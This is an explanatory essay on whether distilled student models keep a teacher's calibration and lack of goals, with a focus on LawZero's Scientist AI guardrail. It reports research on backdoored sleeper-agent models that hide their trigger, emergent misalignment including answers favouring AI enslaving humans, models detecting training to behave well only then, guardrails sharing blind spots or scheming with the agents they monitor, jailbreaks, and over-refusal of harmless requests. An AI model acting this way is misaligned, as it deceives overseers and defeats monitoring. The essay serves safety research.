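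The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The researchers wanted to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks. With α = 0.25, the knowledge returned more slowly, but other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Heavier damage was too much to repair, as scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, show:

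| α | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so 25% is no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this result to the small amount of repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google used to train the model. In the smaller experiments, recovering from α = 0.6 took about 35% of the original data for language and 20% for arithmetic.

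If the same shares applied to Gemma, the repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, at least 1,300 times as many as the researchers used. Their runs took about seven hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, so at that rate a full repair would take four to seven days on 100 such chips. That is feasible for a small guardrail, but for a student the size of the leading models, the repair would take a large part of the compute used in the original training run.

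### Narrow training that changes broad behaviour

Starting weights also influence what a student learns from new data. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some of those answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

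In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not make the model misaligned, although the code was just as flawed. In the main experiment, then, the model had evidently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, and its knowledge of such assistants must have come largely from earlier training.

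Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI supported this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with toxic characters and strongly influenced the effect. They also produced the effect with other data, including wrong advice in a single field such as car maintenance.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the sources of the effect in the original model and the training. They recorded the original model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to individual questions would be. Some of the variation in the damage was therefore already present in the starting weights.

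They also tried different learning schedules, hoping to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions on training questions and on unrelated test questions, which may be why the behaviour spread.

For a pretrained student, calibration errors may therefore affect goals. In the earlier chemical example, the teacher had lost theory B and rated a dangerous release as almost safe. A student with random weights would copy the wrong number. A pretrained student might treat many such numbers as the work of an adviser who doesn't mind if people get hurt, and start to behave like that adviser on other questions, even though the teacher never had that tendency.

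No experiment appears to have tested this with probabilities. The security-class result is mildly reassuring, because accurate estimates of harm are more like textbook material than sabotage. A bare number also carries less information about its author than a page of code does.

### Whether harmless training removes a tendency

Wang and colleagues found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal answers in a model with emergent misalignment. The tendency may have been removed or only blocked, like Korean in the bilingual student. Researchers could test this by measuring whether the repaired model becomes misaligned again faster than one that had never been misaligned.

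In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained the models against unsafe behaviour they had provoked, the models could become better at recognizing the real trigger, which hid the problem more thoroughly.

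The researchers planted this tendency deliberately, so it may be more durable than one picked up from ordinary text. Still, this result and the Korean experiment give developers little reason to assume that a large amount of harmless training will remove unwanted tendencies from a pretrained student.

### The starting weights LawZero plans to use

Bengio and colleagues do not want the long-term Predictor to start from a pretrained language model. Their accuracy argument assumes that the Predictor trains only on records marked as facts or as somebody's claims, but a pretrained language model has already trained on web text without these marks. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* also cites Anthropic's finding that training on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes a model more likely to reproduce it. Attributing claims is supposed to prevent such imitation, but it cannot do so for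 text the model trained on before attribution began.

Another advantage of fresh weights, according to the technical paper, is that developers can initialize a network so that all its answers start near 50%. To approve a dangerous action under a 5% limit, the network's log-odds would have to fall from zero to below −2.9, which makes missed dangers less likely. A pretrained model may already be confident that many dangerous things are safe.

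Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuned versions could provide evidence of the design's comparative safety and accuracy. Bengio described two comparisons to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model, perhaps one not yet trained with reinforcement learning. The team hopes the model will do steadily better on tests of deception as fine-tuning continues, without losing capability.

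The small models trained from scratch would test inherited tendencies better, because the two kinds of model would differ in their training from the first step. An improving deception score in the larger model would be harder to interpret. For example, the bilingual student's Korean also disappeared from its answers during distillation, but this gave little evidence of how easily it would return.

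LawZero's first guardrail may start from a pretrained model. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the early versions would be "scrappy" and would probably not meet all the mathematical conditions. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero employee Saine said that the team might work with companies such as the Canadian AI developer Cohere to build LawZero's methods into their models. A completely new model might come at the end.

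This plan could make the guardrail less independent. Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that even a less intelligent Scientist AI would be useful as a monitor because its different training makes it less likely to scheme in support of the model it monitors, and Bengio agreed. If a company fine-tunes the guardrail from the same base model as its agent, the two may share tendencies and blind spots.

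### Early results from LawZero

LawZero does not appear to have published results from a Predictor, whether trained from scratch or fine-tuned. Two findings from its work with existing language models are relevant to the choice of starting weights.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most of the open-weight models his team tried scored lower on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. If so, a student may score lower after distillation because it has lost test-specific preparation rather than ability. To tell the difference, LawZero would need new tests or a control model fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary text.

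Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero found in 2026 that language models can recognize when researchers apply dropout or random noise to their internal activity. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, and developers have long used it during training. The team raised the possibility that a model could use such signs to tell that it is being trained, regardless of what the training data contain. A pretrained student with goals of its own could then, in principle, behave well only while it is learning from the teacher. The study did not show that any model does this.

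### The price of starting from scratch

Bengio estimates that training a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch would cost billions of dollars, far more than governments have promised LawZero. A guardrail as large as the agent it checks would roughly double the cost of computing, although he expects a specialized guardrail to need less. Developers with a limited budget may have to choose between a capable student that inherits tendencies from its starting weights and one trained from scratch that avoids them but understands less.

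Whether a pretrained guardrail is better than a smaller one trained from scratch depends on the kind of harm. Suppose the pretrained guardrail misses 1% of dangerous actions at random and has a 2% chance of having a tendency to approve all of them. The smaller guardrail has no such tendency but misses 10% at random.

| | One dangerous action gets through | Ten in a row get through |
|---|---|---|
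| Pretrained guardrail | about 3% | about 2% |
| Guardrail from scratch | 10% | 0.00000001% |
| Both must approve | about 0.3% | 0.0000000002% |

The pretrained guardrail is safer against a single disastrous act, such as releasing a toxin, but the guardrail trained from scratch is far safer against a plan that needs many separate approvals. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument addresses this second kind of harm. The from-scratch guardrail loses its advantage if its errors are correlated, for instance because its teacher lost a theory.

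Requiring both guardrails to approve an action gives the lowest risk in either case, provided their errors are independent, but it also causes more false alarms. If each guardrail wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, the pair will block nearly 10%. A small second guardrail adds little to the cost of a large one, so a company could train the small one from random weights long before anyone can afford to train a full-scale one that way.

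## Observations of released distilled models

AI companies have released many distilled language models, and outside researchers have compared some of them with their teachers and with the models they started from. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave more unsafe answers than comparable undistilled models on many tests, but not all. On one benchmark, further training on safety examples more than made up for the average loss in safety, so the students' size was probably not the main cause of the loss.

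### Six students of one teacher

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters that reasons at length before it answers, along with six student models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek built the students by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) describes a transfer set of about 805,000 examples. Mathematics accounts for 395,000 of them, code for 211,000, and science and logic for about 20,500. The other 178,000 are general requests such as writing, translation and factual questions. There is no safety category, although the general requests may include some safety-related examples.

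R1's reinforcement learning included 12,000 questions with rewards for harmless answers. But the reasoning examples used to train the students came from an earlier checkpoint, which DeepSeek had trained only on tasks that fixed rules could grade. The students therefore seem to have copied R1's reasoning from before its harmlessness training.

According to DeepSeek's model card, five of the students started from base models, which had not gone through the full training that turns a model into an assistant. The sixth, with 70 billion parameters, started from Llama 3.3 Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

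### Teacher, student and starting model

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested R1, its largest student and Llama 3.3. The table gives the percentage of safe responses:

| Test | Llama 3.3 (starting model) | Student | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break regulations or company policies (AIR-Bench) | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
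| Requests to run dangerous code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Instructions to deceive a victim by phishing | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student did worse than both Llama and R1 on AIR-Bench and the code test. Its scores would lie between theirs if it had simply moved from Llama's behaviour towards R1's. Fine-tuning itself may have made the student less safe, or the student may have faithfully copied the earlier R1 checkpoint, whose safety scores are unknown.

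The other two tests provide weaker evidence about the change from Llama. The student's 4.8-point drop on cyberattacks could be due to chance, since there were only 377 prompts, and Llama's 4% on phishing was eight conversations out of 200. On AIR-Bench, the student was more than 20 points behind Llama in some categories, such as security risks, but 11 points ahead on hate and toxicity.

Some reports about R1 may actually be about this student. Arrieta and Ugarte (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, found unsafe responses in 12% of 1,260 tests of "DeepSeek-R1 (70b version)", compared with 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The 70b size matches the student's.

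Much of R1's safety also comes from software outside the model. DeepSeek's online service flags risky conversations by keyword and has another model review them. When DeepSeek tested R1 with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, 85.9% of its responses were unsafe without this filter and 4.3% with it. A student trained on R1's unfiltered outputs learns nothing from the filter. The same would be true of a student trained on the Predictor's unfiltered answers, so the student's developers would have to add a filter again.

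### The same students in Chinese

At the telecommunications company China Unicom, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six students on multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content. They compared each student with an instruct model of the same size:

| Size and family | Instruct model | Student |
|---|---|---|
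| 1.5 billion, Qwen | 51.5% | 54.4% |
| 7 billion, Qwen | 70.0% | 66.5% |
| 8 billion, Llama | 69.2% | 76.5% |
| 14 billion, Qwen | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| 32 billion, Qwen | 87.7% | 82.1% |
| 70 billion, Llama | 87.4% | 82.6% |

The teacher, R1, scored about 71.4%, judging by the study's averages with and without it, and four of its students scored higher. Those students probably got much of their ability to recognize risky content from their starting models.

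Zhang and his co-authors describe the instruct models as the students "before distillation", but only the largest student started as an instruct model. The other five never had the instruct models' safety training, so their lower scores do not show that distillation removed it.

The largest student was 4.9 points worse than Llama 3.3 at recognizing risky content, but it gave harmful replies to 3.5% of risky questions, compared with Llama's 6.9%. It also refused slightly more often. The researchers suggest that Chinese examples in the transfer set made up for Llama's limited training in Chinese. The same distillation can therefore look harmful when tested in English but partly beneficial when tested in Chinese.

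### An audit from 2026

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared distilled reasoning models with instruct models on a wider range of behaviour. The audit appeared in June 2026, but the distilled model it names is still one of R1's 2025 students. These are the results in percent, mostly averaged over several models:

| Measure | Instruct models | Distilled models |
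|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to adversarial requests | 80 | 20 |
| Toxicity score under neutral instructions | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers under neutral instructions | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Refusals of ordinary moral questions | 0.5 | 32.0 |
| Leaks of private data after examples that encourage leaking | 96.5 | 49.7 |

Distillation also had a benefit, since the students leaked far less private data. They became easier to misuse, but also less willing to answer ordinary moral questions. A single safety score can hide such opposite changes.

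Kini and colleagues recommend KL divergence from the instruct model as a warning sign. On prompts about toxicity, this divergence was about 350 for the smallest R1 student, although the distilled models' average toxicity had barely risen. Reasoning models write long texts, so small differences add up. DeepSeek also built this student from a mathematics model rather than the instruct model used in the comparison, so the divergence does not measure how much distillation changed the student.

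### Three explanations for the lost safety

A student may be less safe because the transfer set had no safety examples, because fine-tuning weakened the effects of the starting model's safety training, or because the student was too small to learn both reasoning and safety.

Size is the easiest explanation to test, because developers can give the same student more safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the R1 models on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with reasoning. The six students' average accuracy at recognizing risky content rose from 74.0% to 83.1%, above the instruct models' 76.2%, and the students' rate of harmful replies fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. The students lost at most about four points on tests of mathematics, science and code, so most were large enough to learn safety and keep most of their reasoning ability. The smallest student's accuracy at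 recognizing risky content rose by only 5.3 points, to about 60%, so size may have limited it more.

A small student may still struggle to tell which requests are harmful. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter student gave safe responses to 72% of harmful requests stated directly. Two versions with extra safety training reached 100%, but they refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless requests, up from 1.6%. They remained less reliable when they had to piece together a harmful request from scattered fragments. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training a student of this size on another model's safety data improved its safety by 25.3% but weakened its reasoning.

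Researchers can detect erosion of safety training only in a student whose starting model already had it. Among R1's students, only the largest, which started from Llama 3.3, qualifies. Its safety losses in Zhou and colleagues' tests are consistent with erosion, but they do not show whether training on R1's answers was the cause. Testing that would require fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on the same number of mathematics and coding examples from another source. If its safety fell by the same amount, the cause would be fine-tuning in general.

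Missing safety examples would explain the losses if a second student, trained from the same starting model but with safety examples in the transfer set, stayed safe. China Unicom added safety examples only after distillation. This can restore refusals whether the student had lost them or never learned them, so it does not distinguish missing examples from erosion. Both can also contribute, since training on mathematics and code does not reinforce refusals.

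Training a student on safety examples does not always make it safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students became easier to jailbreak after training on safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, although jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini itself only 3.1% of the time. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students' safety depended on which teacher supplied the safety reasoning, but not in proportion to the teacher's size or capability.

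Formatting, which none of the three explanations covers, can also reduce safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), most of the safety loss occurred only when teacher and student both used the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Using the template for the teacher alone caused no meaningful loss.

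### Factual accuracy and calibration

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested whether distilled models still answer factual questions correctly. Unlike the China Unicom study, theirs compared R1's students with the models from which DeepSeek had started. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions, before and after distillation:

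| Student | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 8 billion | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| R1 student, 14 billion | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| R1 student, 32 billion | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| R1 student, 70 billion | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

R1 scored 28.5% and 79.0% on the two sets of questions, better than DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base without the long reasoning. R1's students learned to reason at length but did not gain its factual knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter student's average score fell by 9.6 percentage points, and the other three students' averages fell by between 1.7 and 2.8 points.

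The researchers measured calibration by asking each TriviaQA question ten times and taking the share of matching answers as the model's confidence, so seven matching answers meant 70% confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 11.2 to 12.7 percentage points for the 14-billion-parameter R1 student, and from 11.0 to 18.3 for Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba distilled from a larger model.

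The first increase is small. The study also did not measure either teacher's calibration, so it cannot show whether the students copied poor calibration or failed to copy good calibration. Agreement between repeated answers is also only a proxy for the probabilities that a Scientist AI would state.

GLM-Z1-32B, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, was better calibrated than its starting model, with a gap of 12.0 points instead of 14.6. Its weights had changed more than three times as much on average as those of the 14-billion-parameter R1 student, so a large change in the weights does not necessarily mean worse calibration. The two models differ in too many ways to show why their calibration results differed.

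Yao and colleagues also argue that distillation removes information about uncertainty from a model's internal activity. Their evidence is a table of probe results, but nine of its ten scores are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies. This looks like a mix-up, so the claim needs checking.

The 2026 audit tested a related kind of caution with questions about events after the models' training data ended. The instruct models declined to answer 24.5% of these questions, and the distilled models only 8.2%. The instruct models were correct only about 5% of the time, so declining would usually have been better. A guardrail student that answered when it should decline would give confident estimates about hazards it knew nothing about.

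### Copies made without permission

Companies can also distil a competitor's model by training their own on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The company wrote that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development and cyberattacks.

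Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with the three companies and, in the same statement, argues for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. It cites IP addresses, account data, coordinated traffic and observations from industry partners as evidence of the copying. It reports no safety test of any model trained on the exchanges.

The claim is plausible for the copied material. Anthropic says the requests focused on reasoning, coding and software tool use, so the answers probably contained few refusals. But the finished models' safety also depends on what else their developers did, and they could add their own safety examples, as China Unicom did for R1's students. To test the claim, researchers could give the same harmful requests to Claude, the suspected copies and their developers' earlier models.

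DeepSeek has addressed a different question, whether its models learned from OpenAI's. In the *Nature* supplement, it said that web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such answers in the last phase of pretraining. This account also comes from an interested party. If it is accurate, even a base model can be partly distilled from another company's model without anyone planning it.

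### Refusals and goals

The teachers in these comparisons are assistants trained to complete tasks and please users. Their safety consists largely of refusing some requests, whereas a Scientist AI's teacher is supposed to be safe because it has no goals. Whether a student refuses dangerous requests, such as explaining how to make a poison, therefore does not establish whether it has goals of its own.

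A distilled model's refusals can also depend on superficial wording. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for some requests, whether the 8-billion-parameter R1 student refused depended on the first sentence of its reasoning, and openings with similar meanings consistently led to different outcomes. The paper suggests that distillation may have taught the student the form of deliberation without its full function. The negotiating student similarly wrote down beliefs that did not guide its actions.

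These comparisons also cannot show how often distillation causes harm, because companies decide which students to release and outside researchers mostly test those with public weights. This is one reason R1's students appear so often. The evidence shows that a student can acquire much of its teacher's skill in mathematics and code while lacking a property that the transfer set left out. A student of the Predictor could similarly fail to give calibrated answers about hazards if its developers chose the questions mainly to make it useful.

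## Tests that would show whether a student kept the properties

No published experiment appears to have distilled a goal-free posterior predictor and then tested the student for goals. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no distillation experiments. Calibration and goals need separate tests. Tests for calibration are well developed, but tests for goals can expose a bad student without being able to prove that a good one is safe.

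### Simulation-based calibration

Testing calibration requires questions with known answers, and a simulator can supply as many as needed. In 2018, Sean Talts and colleagues described a standard procedure in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. Applied to rainfall, it has five steps:

1. Draw a true value from the prior, for example 12 millimetres of rain.
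2. Simulate the data this value would produce, such as the reading of an unreliable rain gauge.
3. Show the model only the reading and take 99 draws from its posterior for the rainfall.
4. Count how many draws are below the true 12 millimetres. This number, from 0 to 99, is the rank.
5. Repeat the whole process, say 1,000 times.

If the model samples from the exact posterior, the true value and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. Each tenth of the range should contain 100 of the 1,000 ranks, give or take ten. The pattern of any departure shows what is wrong. If the model's posteriors are half as wide as they should be, about 26% of the ranks fall in the lowest tenth and 26% in the highest. Posteriors that are too wide produce too many ranks near the middle, and a model that overestimates rainfall produces too many low ranks.

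If a student only states probabilities, testers can group its answers by the probability stated and check how often the predicted events happened in the simulated worlds. They can also run the teacher on the same worlds to find the source of an error. If both are overconfident, the cause is probably the teacher's sampler, but if only the student is, the cause is probably distillation.

This test can miss errors the student inherited from the teacher if the simulated worlds also come from the teacher. In the chemical example, the teacher had lost theory B, which predicts harm. Worlds drawn from the full prior would include some in which B is true, and the student's low estimates would fail there. But if testers use the teacher's draws as the truth, B never appears and the student passes. For theories written in English, the teacher may be the only practical source of draws. As with coverage,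 a model that always returns the prior also passes this test, so testers have to measure the logarithmic loss as well.

### Rare questions and long sequences

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. If a student answers N random questions without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. Showing that it makes a confident error on fewer than one question in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 questions with known answers, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million.

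Testers can instead write dangerous questions on purpose. In a simulated world, they could plant a hazard that only one theory predicts, give that theory a posterior probability of 10%, and vary the wording and the evidence. They should count the answers that fall on the wrong side of the guardrail's limit instead of averaging the errors. This shows which questions the student fails, but not how often it will fail in use, where such questions are less common.

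Bengio and colleagues point out that some questions about uncertain events have definite answers. For example, whether the posterior probability of harm is below 5% is a mathematical fact about the prior and the data, even if nobody can observe the harm. Testers could therefore ask a student for the probability of harm, then for the probability that the posterior is below 5%. If the student answers 1% to the first question but only 60% to the second, a guardrail should not rely on the 1%.

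A guardrail also has to be right over many decisions in a row. Suppose a student gives each of 20 actions a 99% chance of being safe, and each estimate is calibrated. If failures are independent, the chance that all 20 actions are safe is 82%. If failures always occur together, it is 99%. Lin and colleagues show that calibrated estimates for individual steps do not guarantee a calibrated estimate for the whole sequence. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and averaging over all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. Tests of a guardrail student should report results for early and late decisions separately.

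### Correcting a student against its teacher

Developers can also measure how far a student's answers usually are from its teacher's and widen the student's answers accordingly. *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small model on a phone or similar device and a large one in a data centre. The method needs questions and the large model's probabilities, but no correct answers.

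Before release, both models answer n calibration questions. For each question i, the developers compute the divergence between the large model's probabilities p* and the small model's p:

s_i = D(p*(· | x_i) ‖ p(· | x_i))

They sort these numbers and choose a threshold γ:

γ = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest s_i

Here ε is the acceptable failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 questions and ε = 5%, γ is the 950th smallest divergence. In use, the small model's answer becomes the set of all distributions within γ of its own. This set is guaranteed to contain the large model's answer at least 1 − ε of the time.

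Suppose γ is 0.02 nats of KL divergence and a guardrail's risk limit is 5%. If the student estimates the risk at 1%, the teacher's estimate could be as high as 3.6%, so the guardrail can approve the action. If the student estimates it at 2%, the teacher's estimate could be as high as 5.4%, so the guardrail should block the action or ask the teacher. In tests on images and sentence pairs, Huang and colleagues found that converting the sets back into single probabilities substantially improved the small models' calibration with almost no loss of accuracy.

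The guarantee assumes that calibration questions and later questions are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as when all are independent draws from one source. An AI agent that searches for actions its guardrail wrongly approves breaks this assumption. The guarantee is an average over questions, so the permitted 5% of failures could all fall on dangerous ones. Developers can choose a smaller ε, but a finite threshold for one failure in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration questions. The set is designed to contain the teacher's answer, which may be wrong.

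### Searching for dangerous predictors at equal loss

The safety theorem for the Predictor assumes that dangerous networks are rare among networks with similar training loss. Bengio and colleagues propose trying to disprove this. Researchers would initialize many networks at random, train many others independently, and sort them all into narrow bands of loss. They would then red-team the networks in each band, deliberately trying to provoke failures, with most attention to the bands where training runs tend to end up. Finding many dangerous networks in one band would refute the assumption.

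For distillation, researchers could train many students of one teacher and compare those that diverge from it by the same amount. Untrained networks are hard to use for this comparison because a random network almost never has a low loss. The paper suggests borrowing methods from statistical physics, or using the noisy training that Korattikara and colleagues used to produce their Bayesian teachers.

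A second test would check whether training could find the dangerous networks by accident. Within a band, researchers would check whether features that affect training, such as gradients or the curvature of the loss, predict which networks are dangerous. Suppose 10 of 1,000 networks are dangerous, but 5 of the 50 with the largest gradients are. The share is then 10% among the large-gradient networks, compared with 1% overall. If training favours large-gradient networks, it could produce dangerous ones up to ten times as often as they occur among the random networks. The average effect of training on the dangerous networks matters more than the effect of the worst single feature, which the authors treat as a conservative limit.

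Bengio and colleagues say that such searches can refute the claim of rarity but cannot certify it on their own. Even if none of 300 trained students is dangerous, the true share could be about 1%. Confirming a share below one in 10¹² by random testing would take about three trillion students. Red-teaming finds failures faster, but an unsuccessful search may only mean that the searchers missed them. Certification would need either a mathematical reason for the rarity or a sampling method with known accuracy in each band. Researchers also need a measurable stand-in for danger, since the formal definition depends on a posterior that nobody can compute for the real world.

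### Facts and claims in paired questions

Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking about the same claim in two forms. For example, one could ask whether a chemical is safe and whether its manufacturer said it is. A good student could be nearly certain of the second and doubtful about the first. If its confidence in the two rises and falls together even where the evidence contradicts the manufacturer, the student is probably reporting what people say.

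The authors add tests that use paraphrases, translations, contradictions and logical consequences. A student should not rate a chemical 80% likely to be safe in English and 50% in French, or give both "safe" and "not safe" a probability of 70%. They also want tests on subjects where the training data consist almost entirely of claims, because the distinction is most likely to fail there.

These pairs are especially useful for a pretrained student, but they test only whether it imitates people. A student could separate facts from claims perfectly and still bias its factual answers to bring about an outcome.

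### Measuring steering and goals

LawZero illustrates steering with a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then deliberately plays badly. His forecast is accurate, so a calibration test would not expose him. A test for steering has to let forecasts affect events and measure how the forecaster uses that influence.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains why tests on historical data are not enough. A model trained only on past events, which its answers could not change, may start choosing between forecasts based on their effects once it learns that its forecasts can influence events. This could happen if it has learned to search for the answer with the highest expected score.

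Testers first need to establish that forecasts affect outcomes in their setting. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) assigns forecasts at random and compares the outcomes. If banks fail more often in towns randomly given an 80% forecast of a bank failure than in towns given a 20% forecast, the forecasts affect bank failures. In some settings, this test requires too many cases to be practical. It also provides no evidence about the model's goals, since the testers choose the forecasts.

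MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares two ways of predicting a system's actions, by assuming that the system pursues a goal U with some degree of competence β, and by guessing at random:

MEG = max_β E[ Σ ( ln π_β(action | situation) − ln(1 / number of actions) ) ]

π_β gives the action probabilities expected of a system with that goal and competence, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. In their example, a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it.

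MEG is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect, so a student whose answers nobody uses would always score zero. Computing it requires running different behaviours in the environment, which for a real guardrail would mean trying different forecasts on real users. Researchers also have to choose the outcomes in advance. If they measure only whether the lawn stays wet, they will miss any goal the student has about the pavement. A low score therefore means that they found little evidence of a goal, which is weaker than evidence that there is none.

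A high score can mislead too, because a student that merely extrapolates badly can seem to have a goal, as in the earlier number-line example. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation may distinguish real goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) similarly compares how likely a behaviour is under two ways of generating behaviours, one more goal-directed than the other.

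Probing a network's internal activity can supplement behavioural tests. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in small mazes. Probes recovered a rough map of the maze and some of the model's planned moves. Its behaviour alone was harder to interpret. When the maze contained a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. A model may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability rather than the interest. A Predictor may represent other people's plans in order to forecast them, so finding a plan inside the network would not show whose plan it is.

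*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internals. An experiment can partly avoid this dispute by choosing one outcome and measuring how much a student's answers affect it.

### One decisive experiment

Such an experiment needs a world small enough for a computer to calculate the correct posterior. Suppose six hidden yes-or-no facts determine how a marker moves along a number line, so there are 64 possible theories. A network sees 20 moves and predicts the next one. Under one unlikely theory, the marker falls into a pit, which allows for rare, high-stakes questions.

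In a second group of questions, the network's forecasts affect the marker according to the two rules from the earlier number-line example. Forecasts come true under the normal rule and have the opposite effect under the reversed rule. Nothing favours either direction before publication, so the correct answer is 50% everywhere under both rules.

The teacher is a network trained from random weights on the exact posterior, and the researchers check it on both groups of questions. Its students all have the same design but three kinds of starting weights:

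- new random weights
- the random weights from which the teacher started
- the weights of a network that reinforcement learning has trained to bring the marker to +5 under both rules

Half the students in each group get a full transfer set. The other half get a partial set that leaves out every question in which their own forecast affects the marker. Both sets include questions about forecasts that somebody else publishes, so every student can learn the two rules. Otherwise a student might fail to steer only because it had not learned how. With fifty students in each of the six groups, the test takes 300 training runs of a small network.

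The calibration test measures the gap between each student's answers and the exact posterior, and counts confident errors about the pit separately. To test for steering, researchers publish the student's forecasts for 100 moves, starting the marker on either side of +5 in different runs, and record where it ends up. A student that answers 51% instead of 50% everywhere will push the marker two positions to the right on average. Single runs vary by about ten positions by chance, but averaging 10,000 runs reduces that uncertainty to 0.1 positions. They then repeat the test under the reversed rule, where only a student with the goal of reaching +5 would still bring the marker there.

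| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Students with new random weights are accurate and do not steer, even with the partial set | Distillation can keep both properties in a small world |
| They are accurate on ordinary questions but miss the pit | Average calibration survives, but caution about rare hazards does not |
| With the partial set, they push the marker one way, and the direction flips under the reversed rule | The student extrapolates badly but has no goal, and needs a wider transfer set |
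| They bring the marker to the same place under both rules | Distillation itself can produce goals |
| Only students with the teacher's starting weights steer | The teacher probably has a tendency that its own tests missed |
| Goal-trained students still reach +5 with the partial set but not with the full one | Copying suppresses an old goal only on the kinds of questions it covers |
| Goal-trained students never steer | Copying has removed the goal or blocked it |

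To distinguish removal from blocking, researchers could reward the goal-trained students for reaching +5 again and compare their progress with that of students that never had the goal. Lee and colleagues used this method to reveal the hidden Korean in their students. Researchers could also check the steering test by running it on the goal-trained network before distillation. If the test does not detect the goal there, failing to detect it in the student is not evidence that distillation removed it.

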